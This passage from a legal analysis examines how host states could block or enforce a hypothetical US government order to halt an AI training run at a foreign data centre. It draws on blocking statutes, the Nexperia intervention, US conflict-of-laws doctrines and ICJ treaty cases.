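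An Austrian case is an exception, and it involved American ownership. In 2007 the bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about a hundred Cuban customers while the American fund Cerberus was buying it. Under the US Treasury's Cuba regulations, the bank would have needed permission to keep them. Austria opened proceedings against the bank, then dropped them after the United States gave the bank a licence and the bank reversed its decision. The blocking regulation seems to have worked here, but the conflict ended because Washington agreed to an exemption that mattered little to it. A US government that believed a training run was dangerous would be less accommodating.

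The Commission has also let companies comply. In 2020 it authorised Clearstream, which holds securities for German investors, to apply US sanctions to the shares and dividends of IFIC, a German company owned by the Iranian state. IFIC challenged the authorisation and complained that it had not been heard, but in 2023 the EU's General Court dismissed the case and held that the Commission did not have to consult IFIC or weigh its interests. If a data centre applied for authorisation to stop a training run, a local customer that depended on the run might not get a hearing either.

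The regulation's largest test was Iran, and the results were poor. After 2018, European companies gave up business there worth billions of dollars. Ruys and Ryngaert mention Renault's and Citroën's joint venture, a Scania bus factory and a Siemens technology deal, and they call the effectiveness of blocking statutes and similar tools "uncertain". The regulation may still have led some companies to stay longer or keep a few contracts, but those with large American businesses plainly feared US penalties more than European ones. TRT World Research Centre's *A Shield with Gaps* argues that the EU cannot make its own companies put European law ahead of access to American markets.

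### A halt order against Variant A in the EU

Suppose a Delaware developer trains a model in Finland through a wholly owned Finnish company, and the US government orders that company to pause for ninety days. Article 11 covers the company because it was formed in the EU. But the regulation's annex lists no US law on AI training or on exports of AI chips to Europe, so Article 5 does not forbid the managers from obeying the order. They also do not have to report it to the European Commission.

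If the Commission did add the law behind the order, the effect would depend on whom the order addressed.

| Order | Effect of Article 5 once the US law is in the annex |
|---|---|
| Finnish subsidiary must stop training | The subsidiary may not obey without an authorisation |
| Delaware parent must make the subsidiary stop | The parent is free to obey, but the Finnish directors probably may not carry out its instructions |
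| Delaware parent must withdraw its engineers and software | The parent is free to obey, and the run may stop without any decision in Finland |

As for the second order, the regulation forbids compliance with requirements that result "directly or indirectly" from a listed law, which seems to include an instruction that the parent gives because of a halt order. The parent could then replace the directors, though the new ones would have the same duty. The third order exposes the main weakness of any blocking statute, because people in California can still stop helping with a run even if the statute forbids people in Finland to stop it.

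The managers could also say that they stopped for reasons of their own. Under *Bank Melli*, they would have to prove it, because a shutdown just after an American order looks like compliance. They might well succeed, because alarming test results are an obvious reason to pause a training run, whereas a phone company has few independent reasons to drop a customer that pays on time. If the US government published good evidence that the model was dangerous, the managers could more easily argue that the evidence, not the order, had persuaded them.

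It is also unclear who would sue. Bank Melli was an outside customer that wanted its telephone service restored. In Variant A there may be no such customer, and the subsidiary and its parent would be unlikely to sue each other, so the Finnish authorities would have to act. Even Germany's maximum fine of €500,000 would make little difference to a company whose parent risked a US fine of $10 million for each day of training.

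The subsidiary could also argue that the regulation does not cover its work. Article 1 protects people engaged in international trade or the movement of capital, and related commercial activities, between the EU and other countries. A Finnish company that sells computing services to a US parent meets that description if the United States counts as one of those countries, and nothing in the text excludes it. But the drafters were thinking of European trade with Cuba and Iran in 1996, and no court appears to have applied the regulation to dealings solely between a subsidiary and its American owner.

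Article 5 would still give European officials some control, because the company would need an authorisation to obey the US order. The Commission could grant it if disobeying the order would seriously damage the EU's interests, which might well be the case with a dangerous model. The company would then stop with the Commission's permission, without the EU conceding anything about US jurisdiction.

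### How a law gets into the annex

The Commission can add a foreign law by delegated act, without proposing new legislation to the Parliament and the Council. The act takes effect unless one of them objects within two months. Either can extend this period by four months. The act can take effect sooner if both say they will not object.

In 2018 the process took the normal time. Trump announced on 8 May that the United States would leave the nuclear agreement, the Commission adopted its update on 6 June, and the update took effect on 7 August, just as the first American sanctions returned. The EU was in time only because the US government had given companies ninety days to end their business in Iran. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply with the June 2026 directive. If the Commission adopted a delegated act on the first day of a ninety-day pause and nobody shortened the objection period,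 the ban on compliance would apply for about the last month of the pause.

The Commission might want to list the relevant law before any halt order, but the blocking statute makes that difficult. It allows the Commission to add laws, regulations and "other legislative instruments" that have extraterritorial application and are "causing adverse effects" on European interests. It is not obvious that a general emergency statute is causing such effects if it has never stopped a training run in Europe. Listing the whole statute would also forbid compliance with sanctions that the EU supports. The Commission could instead list a single executive order or one section of the export regulations, as it has done with some of the Cuba laws. If US officials used a letter to one company, the Commission would probably have to list the regulation that authorised the letter, because the letter itself would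 be hard to classify as legislation.

Since early 2025, the Commission has been under pressure to use this power against US sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC). Dozens of members of the European Parliament asked it that January to add the sanctions to the annex, according to the Union of European Federalists' *Statement on the EU Blocking Statute* (2026). *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by the Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq, argued that the Commission could list Executive Order 14203, the legal basis for the sanctions. JURIST's *EU officials reaffirm support for ICC in response to US sanctions* reported that Slovenia made a similar request after the United States sanctioned four judges, one of them Slovenian. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, also made a similar request in May 2026, according to Middle East Eye's *Spain's Sanchez asks EU to block US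 sanctions on ICC*.

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the Court itself. The chairs of five European Parliament bodies called for the regulation the same day, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament condemns US sanctions on International Criminal Court* (2026). The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warned that European banks, insurers and technology companies could face penalties for serving the Court. It asked the Commission to activate the regulation immediately and not to delay because of the six-month wind-down period. Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) also urged the Commission to act before the temporary US licence expired.

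The Commission has not done so. In November, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called the regulation a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). On 4 December, the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, said the EU was ready to take any measure needed to protect the Court's work, but did not say whether it would use the regulation, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. He said there was still room for diplomacy and pointed to a recent notice on how European companies could keep serving the Court. One of the US waivers ends on 7 April 2027.

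This is discouraging for a government that hopes to use the regulation against a halt order. The Commission has hesitated for almost two years even though the Court is in The Hague and all EU leaders say they support it. EU governments would probably be more divided over an American company's training run, especially if some of them thought the model was dangerous. In 2021 the Commission also consulted the public about reforming the regulation, but the regulation's list of laws has not changed since 2018.

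### The UK's Protection of Trading Interests Act

Parliament passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act in 1980, mainly because of American competition lawsuits against British companies. Section 1 lets a minister act against a foreign measure for regulating international trade if it applies to people doing business in the UK for what they do outside the foreign country, and if it damages "or threatens to damage" British trading interests. The minister first makes an order naming the measure and can then direct particular people not to comply with it. Anyone who disobeys faces an unlimited fine.

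The Act is better suited than the EU regulation to blocking a halt order. A threat of damage is enough, so the minister need not wait for American officials to act. The Act covers anyone doing business in the UK, including an American company's branch there. The minister can also tell one data centre to ignore one US order without blocking a whole statute. The Act defines trade to include any business activity, and a British subsidiary that trains a model for a California parent is providing a service across a border. The UK could cite both points if the US government objected that stopping a training run is a safety measure unrelated to international trade.

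Ministers have used the Act against the kinds of US jurisdiction that a halt order might involve. During the 1982 pipeline dispute, the trade secretary directed four companies not to comply with the American controls. The companies included John Brown, which used American parts, and local subsidiaries of American firms. In 1992 the government made another order against the US Cuba regulations, after Congress ended most licences for American-owned foreign companies to trade with Cuba.

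John Brown shipped its turbines, so in that case the law helped to produce defiance. But the company had a valuable contract and already wanted to deliver, and the direction gave it an official reason to do so. An American developer's subsidiary may have no such wish. When Britain left the EU, it also kept its own version of the EU regulation, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), so it now has both that and the law used in the John Brown case.

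### China's first blocking order

China has recently gone further than either. Its first blocking law, the Ministry of Commerce's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021), resembles the EU regulation in having a duty to report within 30 days, exemptions on request and a right to sue anyone who causes harm by complying with a blocked measure. But it has no annex listing blocked laws. Instead, officials assess a foreign measure and, if they find it unjustified, the ministry issues an order forbidding compliance with it. Unlike the EU regulation, the rules also provide that the government may support companies that suffer large losses because they obeyed the order.

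The ministry left these powers unused for more than five years. On 2 May 2026 it issued its first order, which forbids compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of buying Iranian oil. The order covers asset freezes and transaction bans, according to CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes Ji Wenhua, a law professor who has advised the ministry, as saying the aim was to "nullify their legal effect within Chinese territory" rather than to retaliate more aggressively.

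Shortly before the order, however, China's financial regulator told the largest banks to pause new loans to the same five refineries, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026). The Standard's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US sanctioned refiners* reported that the regulator gave this guidance orally and told the banks not to call in existing loans. The report relies on unnamed sources. If it is right, one part of the Chinese government was protecting the banks from American penalties while another was about to forbid them to comply with the sanctions. China has more control over its banks than any European government has over its own, so this is strong evidence of how much companies, and the officials who supervise them, fear losing access to dollars.

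Private lawsuits may put more pressure on American companies. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes two cases brought by Haiyue, a Chinese state-controlled energy company. In 2023, Haiyue tried to send about $40 million to a Hong Kong supplier through two US banks, but they never completed the transfers. The United States sanctioned the supplier the following year, and the banks said they had frozen the money or released it to the US Treasury. Haiyue is now suing the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai, and both cases are pending.

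Host states could copy the method in the Haiyue cases, where a local customer can sue a local company in a local court over what American officials made its corporate group do. A wholly owned subsidiary in Variant A would be an easy target, since its data centre cannot leave the country. But the host state might hesitate to encourage such lawsuits, because they punish the company that invested there and could deter other developers.

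The 2021 rules are a poor fit for a halt order. They apply when a foreign measure restricts dealings between Chinese companies and a third country, such as purchases of Iranian oil. A US order that stops an American-owned company from training a model for its American parent involves no third country. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, filled this gap with Decree 835, which covers foreign measures of any kind. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"* (2026) includes a translation. Under the decree, officials have to consider whether the foreign state has an "appropriate connection" with the conduct it regulates, and US lawyers would argue that ownership is such a connection.

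Once China's Ministry of Justice announces that a foreign measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help others do so. The ministry can also send prohibition orders to particular companies. Companies that disobey can lose access to public contracts, foreign trade and cross-border data transfers, and foreign companies that promote the measure can have their Chinese assets frozen. These penalties could cost a company far more than a European fine.

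So far the ministry has used the decree only against the EU. In May and August 2026 it made findings against requests for information in European investigations of two Chinese companies, Nuctech and JD.com. The findings limited the information that companies could send from China but did not stop the investigations, according to CMS's *State Council Decree 835* (2026). As of August the ministry had published no prohibition orders. The decree also asserts China's right to regulate conduct abroad that has an appropriate connection with China, so Beijing can't easily object to extraterritorial jurisdiction in principle.

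| Law | Who activates it, and how | Whether it could cover a halt order against a US-owned subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation, 1996 | The Commission adds a US law to the annex; Parliament and Council can object | Yes, once the US law is listed |
| UK Act, 1980 | A minister names the measure and gives directions | Probably, if stopping the run counts as regulating international trade |
| China's rules, 2021 | The Ministry of Commerce issues an order | Probably not, unless a third country is involved |
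| China's Decree 835, 2026 | The Ministry of Justice announces a finding or orders particular companies not to comply | Yes, if the ministry rejects the US claim of jurisdiction |

### The Gulf states

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia appears to have a general blocking statute, which would forbid companies from following another government's instructions. The UAE did have a 1972 law that enforced the Arab League's boycott of Israel, but that law restricted whom companies could deal with, and the UAE repealed it in 2020.

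Either country could pass a blocking statute quickly, and the British model would suit it better than the European one. A minister should be able to block a single order within hours, because a training run can stop in minutes. The statute should cover both branches and local companies, and should apply to instructions passed on by a foreign parent as well as direct orders. It should also let engineers shut down a run in an emergency without waiting for permission, because the law could otherwise keep a dangerous model running.

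The risk for a Gulf government is American retaliation. The chip approvals for G42 and Core42 come up for renewal in April 2027, and officials in Washington would ask why the UAE had just made it illegal to follow US orders. A narrower law might cause less trouble. It could require companies to report any foreign order to stop training and, except in an emergency, to wait for a minister's approval before obeying it. The minister could approve most requests, which would give American officials the shutdowns they wanted and the UAE a record that it had made the decisions itself.

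## What a host state can order a company on its soil to do

A blocking statute forbids companies to obey a foreign order, but a host state can also tell a particular company what to do. This is its strongest legal position, because it doesn't depend on who owns the company. The host state's judges, ministers and police can give orders on its territory and carry them out, while US officials may not enforce a halt order there without its consent. The court held in *Lotus* that, unless a rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State", though US lawyers can cite the same judgment for a state's freedom to regulate conduct abroad.

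The host state's courts would not normally help US officials either. If the Treasury fined the subsidiary for continuing a training run, a local judge would probably refuse to enforce the fine. US Chief Justice John Marshall stated the principle in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". The host state's main difficulty is that the subsidiary's managers may stop the run anyway because their American parent tells them to.

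### Lawsuits, directors and requisition

A customer that has paid for computing time can ask a local court to stop the data centre from cutting it off. In *Sensor*, a Dutch judge ordered an American-owned company to deliver goods despite the US embargo. Minority shareholders can sometimes sue too if the majority is harming the company for its own purposes. But judges are more willing to forbid a company to switch something off than to supervise skilled work for months. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket chain keep a loss-making shop open, even though the lease required it, and left the landlord to claim damages. That case could matter in the Gulf because Abu Dhabi's financial free zone applies English common law.

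Local directors can also refuse to stop the run, though their legal protection varies by country. Dutch directors must serve the interests of the company and its business, not just those of its shareholder. The managers of a German GmbH, the usual form for a subsidiary, must generally follow the shareholders' instructions. English directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, and in Variant A the only member is the American parent. In all three countries, directors can refuse an instruction to break local law, so an order from the host government would strengthen their position. The parent could still dismiss them, unless a court suspended the parent's voting rights or appointed an administrator, as the French court did in *Fruehauf*.

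Ministers can often act without a court. They can issue an emergency direction, which tells a company what to do with its own property, or they can requisition the property or the use of it, as France did with Dresser France's compressors. The United States would have difficulty calling such powers illegitimate, because its own Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill government orders first.

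Some governments have taken over running a foreign-owned company. In September 2022, Germany put the German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft under the trusteeship of a federal agency, which took over the owner's voting rights but not its shares. A host state could also seize the building and the chips outright, which would give it the most control but also give the American owner its strongest claim for compensation.

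### The Dutch intervention in Nexperia

The Dutch government and a Dutch court used two of these tools in the autumn of 2025 against Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, holds it through a company called Yuching. The US Commerce Department had put Wingtech on its Entity List, an export blacklist, in December 2024. At the end of September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to companies at least 50 per cent owned by blacklisted firms (Baker McKenzie, *Dutch Government Uses Rare Emergency Powers to Intervene in Chinese-Owned Nexperia*, 2025), and therefore to Nexperia.

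Dutch officials had meanwhile received reports that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving production, money and intellectual property to a company of his own. On 30 September the economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. The act lets ministers give orders to keep goods available for an emergency. Its original text in Staatsblad (1952), the Dutch official gazette, defines goods to include intangible things, a definition that might well cover model weights.

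For one year, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Karremans, the Dutch minister of economic affairs, could block or reverse company decisions, while regular production continued (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Taylor Wessing notes that the Goods Availability Act does not spell out this power or set criteria for using it, so the minister seems to have wide discretion. Karremans denied having taken control of Nexperia. He described the state's role as that of a supervisor (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025).

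The day after the order, several board members asked the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears company disputes, to investigate Nexperia. The judges acted the same day, according to CMS. They suspended Zhang, appointed a director with the deciding vote and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. Yuching still owned the shares but could no longer outvote anyone. The court left it one share so that it could attend general meetings and receive shareholder information, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

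The minister and the court acted on separate legal grounds. The court considered what Nexperia's own interests required, while the minister was protecting the public's supply of chips. But the court's measures made the minister's order more effective. Karremans, the minister, explained in *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* (2025) that the order worked through the head office's control of its subsidiaries, so he needed the board to cooperate. The state therefore joined the court case and supported the directors who had brought it.

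China responded on 4 October with export controls on Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to Asia, where workers cut them into chips, which they package and test. About 70 per cent of its shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Customers ran short of chips, and some had to stop production. On 19 November, after China began allowing exports again, Karremans suspended his order. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites.

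In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. In August a Chinese court froze Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims from a lawsuit in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million in total, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China.

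By then the group had split. Nexperia had lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, more than half its annual revenue (Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026)). It was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, while the Chinese business rebuilt its own supply chain. The court-appointed officials were looking for investors, possibly for a majority stake, and denied Wingtech's accusation that they wanted to expropriate it.

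### From a chipmaker to a training run

A host state with similar laws could use the Dutch method on a US-owned AI company. Within two days it could forbid the subsidiary to remove chips, delete weights or dismiss staff, and have a court suspend the parent's voting rights. The parent would keep its shares, which would weaken any claim of expropriation. The court based its February decision partly on signs that Nexperia's director had changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions without consulting colleagues. The local head of an AI subsidiary who shut down a run because of a letter from Washington might face a similar complaint.

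Nexperia's own directors asked the court to step in, but in Variant A, the wholly owned subsidiary, the directors may be the parent's employees and unwilling to sue it. Dutch law allows the public prosecutor's office to request an inquiry in the public interest, and a host state without such a rule would need one. The court would also have to find that its measures served the subsidiary. If the parent is the only customer and no longer wants the model, continuing to train it could lose the subsidiary money.

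A host state can also preserve a business more easily than it can make the business do something it doesn't want to do. Karremans said Nexperia's normal production could and even had to continue, but Nexperia already wanted to make chips. *New law will let Dutch gov't force companies to produce for defense* (NL Times, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the Dutch government was working on a separate law to compel a few companies to produce military equipment in an emergency. A host state would probably need an equally explicit power to compel a training run.

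Nexperia is also a poor precedent for defying Washington. The Netherlands had been trying to get Nexperia exempted from the new US ownership rule, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), and it told US officials about the order almost immediately. China, the owner's home country, retaliated. For an American-owned data centre, the home country would be the United States, which has more ways to hurt an AI company than China had to hurt a maker of car chips.

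### How American courts treat conflicting orders

If the host state orders a subsidiary to keep training and the United States orders it to stop, the subsidiary has to break one country's law. American courts have two doctrines that might help it. Foreign state compulsion can excuse conduct that another government required. Under comity, a looser doctrine, judges consider another country's laws and interests out of respect for that country.

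A federal court in Delaware accepted compulsion as a complete defence in *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970). Venezuelan officials had forbidden oil companies to supply an American refiner, and the court held that the companies had not broken US competition law by obeying. Government involvement without compulsion is not enough. In *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide* (1962), Canada had appointed a Canadian subsidiary of Union Carbide to buy a metal during the Second World War. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as a defence to claims that the subsidiary had shut out a rival, because nothing suggested that Canadian law required it to.

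The facts of *United States v. Brodie* (2001) are closer to those of a halt order. Prosecutors charged people at a company that sold water-treatment resins to Cuba, and the defendants relied on Canadian, British and EU blocking laws. The judge let the case continue because those laws forbade companies to obey the embargo but did not require anyone to sell to Cuba. By that reasoning, a subsidiary that defied a halt order would get less help from a general blocking statute than from a host state's order to keep training.

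A diplomatic protest would do little to help the subsidiary, because under *Hartford Fire* a subsidiary that can lawfully stop training faces no true conflict. The host state therefore has to issue a binding order, and it should attach a serious penalty. Under section 442 of the Fourth Restatement, an American court may excuse a violation or reduce the punishment if the company would probably face severe sanctions abroad and has tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

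A developer that asked the host government for the order could fail the requirement of good faith. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company could not produce bank records because the Swiss authorities had forbidden it. The Supreme Court held that the company should not lose its case merely for failing to produce them, and called fear of prosecution a "weighty excuse". But there was no finding that the company had colluded with the Swiss authorities. US lawyers made a similar accusation against Dresser France, and they would search a developer's emails for evidence of collusion.

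Host states should also put their orders in writing when they give them. A published order that names the statute and the penalty would leave less room for dispute in foreign courts. In a case about Chinese vitamin C exporters, China's Ministry of Commerce told American judges that Chinese law had required the companies to fix prices. The US Supreme Court held in *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome* (2018) that courts should give such statements respectful consideration but need not treat them as conclusive. An appeal court accepted China's account in 2021 and threw out a judgment of about $147 million against the exporters, after sixteen years of litigation.

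A company can be punished even when the conflict is genuine. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over evidence did not stop American judges from ordering French companies to produce it. In another case, a judge fined the Swiss trading company Marc Rich $50,000 a day for withholding documents from a grand jury, and the fines continued after the Swiss authorities seized the documents in 1983.

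Most of these cases were about competition or evidence. A halt order would come from the US government itself, which would cite national security, and judges would probably defer to it. In its 1995 guidelines on international competition cases, the Justice Department argued that courts should not use comity to second-guess its decision to sue. It also said that compulsion by a foreign government normally excuses only conduct that a company can carry out entirely within that government's country.

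A host-state order could excuse the subsidiary for continuing the run, and might excuse the parent for failing to stop it. It would not excuse the parent for letting engineers in California keep working on the run, because the host state has no power to compel them there.

### What the host state would still lack

The host state can put guards at the data centre, keep the electricity on and forbid local staff to shut anything down. But a large training run needs frequent repair. In its report on the Llama 3 models (2024), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, roughly one every three hours. Automated systems handled most of them, and staff had to make major interventions only three times. A host state might therefore keep a run going for some time without help from staff in California, provided that the restart software is on local servers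 and the parent cannot disable it.

The host state would have trouble replacing the company's engineers. They can resign, and the Americans among them may do so because the halt order also binds them. Forcing them to work would conflict with the 1930 Forced Labour Convention, which both the UAE and Saudi Arabia have ratified. The convention has an exception for emergencies such as war, fire or famine, but a delayed AI model would hardly qualify.

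| Variant | What the host state can command | What it may still lack | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wholly owned subsidiary | The subsidiary, its directors, the building and the chips | The parent's code, encryption keys and senior engineers | It can prevent a shutdown on site, but the run may fail without the parent |
| B: joint venture with a local majority | The same, with a board that probably wants to continue | The US partner's cloud software and support | The best chance of finishing, especially if local engineers built the model |
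| C: local owner with a US tenant | The building's owner, plus any local staff or branch of the tenant | The tenant's cooperation and usable copies of its model | The chips can do other work, but the tenant's run probably ends |

In Variant C, control of the building may be of little use. The UAE could order G42 to keep the power on at a site like Stargate UAE, and G42 would probably comply willingly. But if the American tenant stopped its own run, G42 would be left with idle chips and perhaps an encrypted file it could not open. It could rent the chips to someone else if US export conditions allowed it.

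In all three variants, a host government that keeps a run going without the developer's safety team also becomes responsible for a risk it may be unable to assess.

### When the host state wants the run to stop

If the host state reviews the evidence and orders the halt itself, the conflict disappears, because the company can obey both governments by stopping. The order rests on the host state's power over its own territory, so it can bind a local company with no American shareholders as easily as a US subsidiary, and local police can enforce it. US officials get the pause they wanted without having to prove that the subsidiary is American, and the host state concedes nothing about jurisdiction.

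The host state needs a law that allows this. A European government might have to use national powers over public safety or essential supplies, because the EU's AI Act generally exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. The government would also want the evidence from Washington in a form its own experts could check, but US officials might be reluctant to share test results that describe how to misuse the model.

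A host state that orders a halt to a training run can also decide how the halt ends. It could require the company to save the partly trained model, let local and American experts test the model together, and set a date for reviewing the order. US officials might disagree with the result. If the host state allowed the run to restart after thirty days but the United States wanted a ninety-day halt, the company would again have two governments to answer to from the thirty-first day. It could obey both by waiting, unless the host state ordered it to resume.

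## International claims, treaty limits and countermeasures

A host state can use its own police and courts to keep a data centre open, but it needs a ruling from an international court or enough pressure on US officials to get a halt order withdrawn. Ruys and Ryngaert think that states could contest some US sanctions in several forums, each with its own limitations. Time would also be short in a dispute over a halt order, because the developer may abandon the run long before a court rules.

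### What the host state would claim

The main claim would be that the United States exceeded the limits customary international law places on jurisdiction. That claim would be strongest if US officials had remotely deleted model weights in the data centre, weaker if they had ordered the subsidiary to stop, and weakest if they had ordered only the Delaware parent to act.

The host state could add a claim under the rule against intervention, which forbids states from coercing each other on matters each may decide freely. AI policy is such a matter, but coercion is hard to show. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) considered US decisions to end aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent and finally ban trade with it. The Court held that the United States had intervened unlawfully by arming rebels, but it did not regard the economic measures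 as a breach of the customary rule. A halt order puts less pressure on a state than a total embargo. A threat to cut off the country's chips unless its government stopped the run would be closer to coercion, because the government would be the target.

The EU takes a broader view in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), which created its Anti-Coercion Instrument. The preamble treats a 1970 UN declaration against using economic measures to make another state subordinate its sovereign rights as customary law. Even on this reading, economic pressure is unlawful only if it passes a threshold that depends on its aims and means. Ruys and Ryngaert cite Alexandra Hofer's finding that UN resolutions against unilateral sanctions divide Western states from others and do not seem to have created a customary ban.

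### *Lotus* and the burden of proof

On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish coal ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a court sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France and Turkey asked the Permanent Court of International Justice whether Turkey had broken international law. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule permitting the prosecution, and Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it.

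The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. US lawyers would rely on the court's statement that restrictions on the independence of states "cannot therefore be presumed".

Critics have attacked the *Lotus* sentence for almost a century. The judges hardly needed it to decide the case, because they treated the Turkish ship as Turkish territory, which gave Turkey a recognised link to the collision. States reversed the result for collisions in a 1958 treaty on the high seas, which lets only the ship's state or the officer's own state prosecute. In the *Arrest Warrant* case of 2002, three ICJ judges called the *Lotus* approach "the high water mark of laissez-faire in international relations" and thought the law had largely moved away from it.

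Neither government would carry a burden of proof in the ordinary sense, because the ICJ said in a 1974 fisheries dispute between Britain and Iceland that it must find the law itself and cannot make a party prove it. The burden matters only if the judges study what states do and find no clear rule, which could easily happen with control-based jurisdiction. A judge who followed *Lotus* would then let the US order stand, while a judge who required a recognised link would ask whether ownership is one.

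The host state can also rely on *Lotus*. If states may make any rule that international law does not prohibit, the UAE is as free to order the run to continue as the United States is to order it to stop, and the judgment provides no basis for choosing between the two orders.

### The International Court of Justice

The ICJ can hear a case against the United States only if the United States has consented. In 1985, during the Nicaragua case, the United States gave notice that it was withdrawing its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. It could still agree to submit a single dispute, as France and Turkey did in *Lotus*, but a government that believed it was preventing a catastrophe would have little reason to agree. The host state therefore needs an existing treaty in which the United States accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

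In the decades after the Second World War, the United States signed treaties of friendship and commerce with several European states, including Italy, Ireland, Germany and the Netherlands. These generally let either side take disputes about the treaty to the International Court of Justice. Finland's treaty with the United States dates from 1934 and appears to have no such clause. The UAE and Saudi Arabia do not appear to have a comparable treaty with the United States.

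Even with a treaty, the host state would have to show that the order breaches a specific provision. The treaties mainly protect each country's companies when they operate in the other country, but a Dutch subsidiary training a model in the Netherlands is operating in its own. The Dutch government would have a stronger claim under the guarantee of free commerce between the two territories, because the subsidiary sells computing to a parent in California. The ICJ refused to limit a similar guarantee to shipping in a 1996 ruling on its jurisdiction in a case between Iran and the United States. US lawyers could reply that the order stops training and affects trade only indirectly.

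Iran's lawsuits are the best guide to what such a treaty can achieve. The United States had let victims of terrorism collect their judgments from the assets of Iranian companies, and it had frozen other Iranian assets. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice under the 1955 Treaty of Amity on 14 June 2016, and the Court gave judgment in *Certain Iranian Assets* on 30 March 2023.

Iran lost its most valuable claim, over the assets of its central bank, Bank Markazi. The Court held, by ten votes to five, that it had no jurisdiction because the bank was not a "company" under the treaty. The only business Iran could cite was buying and managing 22 interests in bonds, which the Court found inseparable from the bank's work as a central bank. Under this test, a state-owned data-centre company that sells computing time would probably count as a company, but a government laboratory that trained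 a model for its own defence ministry might not.

The United States also argued that the Iranian companies should have gone to American courts first. Under customary law, a state that claims for an injury to its company must normally show that the company has exhausted local remedies. The Court excused them because American judges apply a later statute over an earlier treaty, so the companies had no reasonable prospect of enforcing their treaty rights. A host state could make the same argument, but it would be less convincing if the halt order rested on a vague emergency power, because the subsidiary might persuade an American judge that the statute did not authorise the order. It would therefore be prudent for the subsidiary to sue there early. A claim for a breach of the host state's own rights does not require the exhaustion of local remedies.

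The treaty's security clause matters most for a halt order. It allowed a state to take measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests", and the United States claimed wide discretion to decide what was necessary. The ICJ accepted that the United States had some discretion, but held that the Court could review the decision and that the United States had to show the measure was necessary. The United States failed to show this. Its executive order freezing the assets gave reasons related to Iranian banks and money laundering, and did not mention security. The Court contrasted the clause with one in a Djibouti-France treaty, which let a state refuse legal assistance if it "considers" that its security is at risk.

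US officials could avoid that mistake by including their evidence of danger in the halt order. The treaty's separate exception for the arms trade would help them less. The Court read it as covering a country's own arms production and trade, and the arms trade between the two parties, so it would not obviously cover an order meant to keep a foreign model from helping someone build a weapon. The Court also rejected the argument that Iran's alleged support for terrorism gave it "unclean hands". A host state with a poor record on chip smuggling could cite that part of the judgment.

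Ebrahimi's *Between Procedure and Substance* (2026) lists the breaches the Court found, including the unlawful taking of property and interference with free commerce. The Court ordered the United States to pay compensation but left the amount to be decided later, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ICJ Rejects Iran's Bid to Release Assets Frozen by US*. In a dispute over model training, the easiest loss to value would be idle chips. If 16,000 chips stood unused for ninety days, and each could have been rented out for $2 an hour, the loss would be about $69 million. Any profit lost because the model launched three months late would be much harder to prove.

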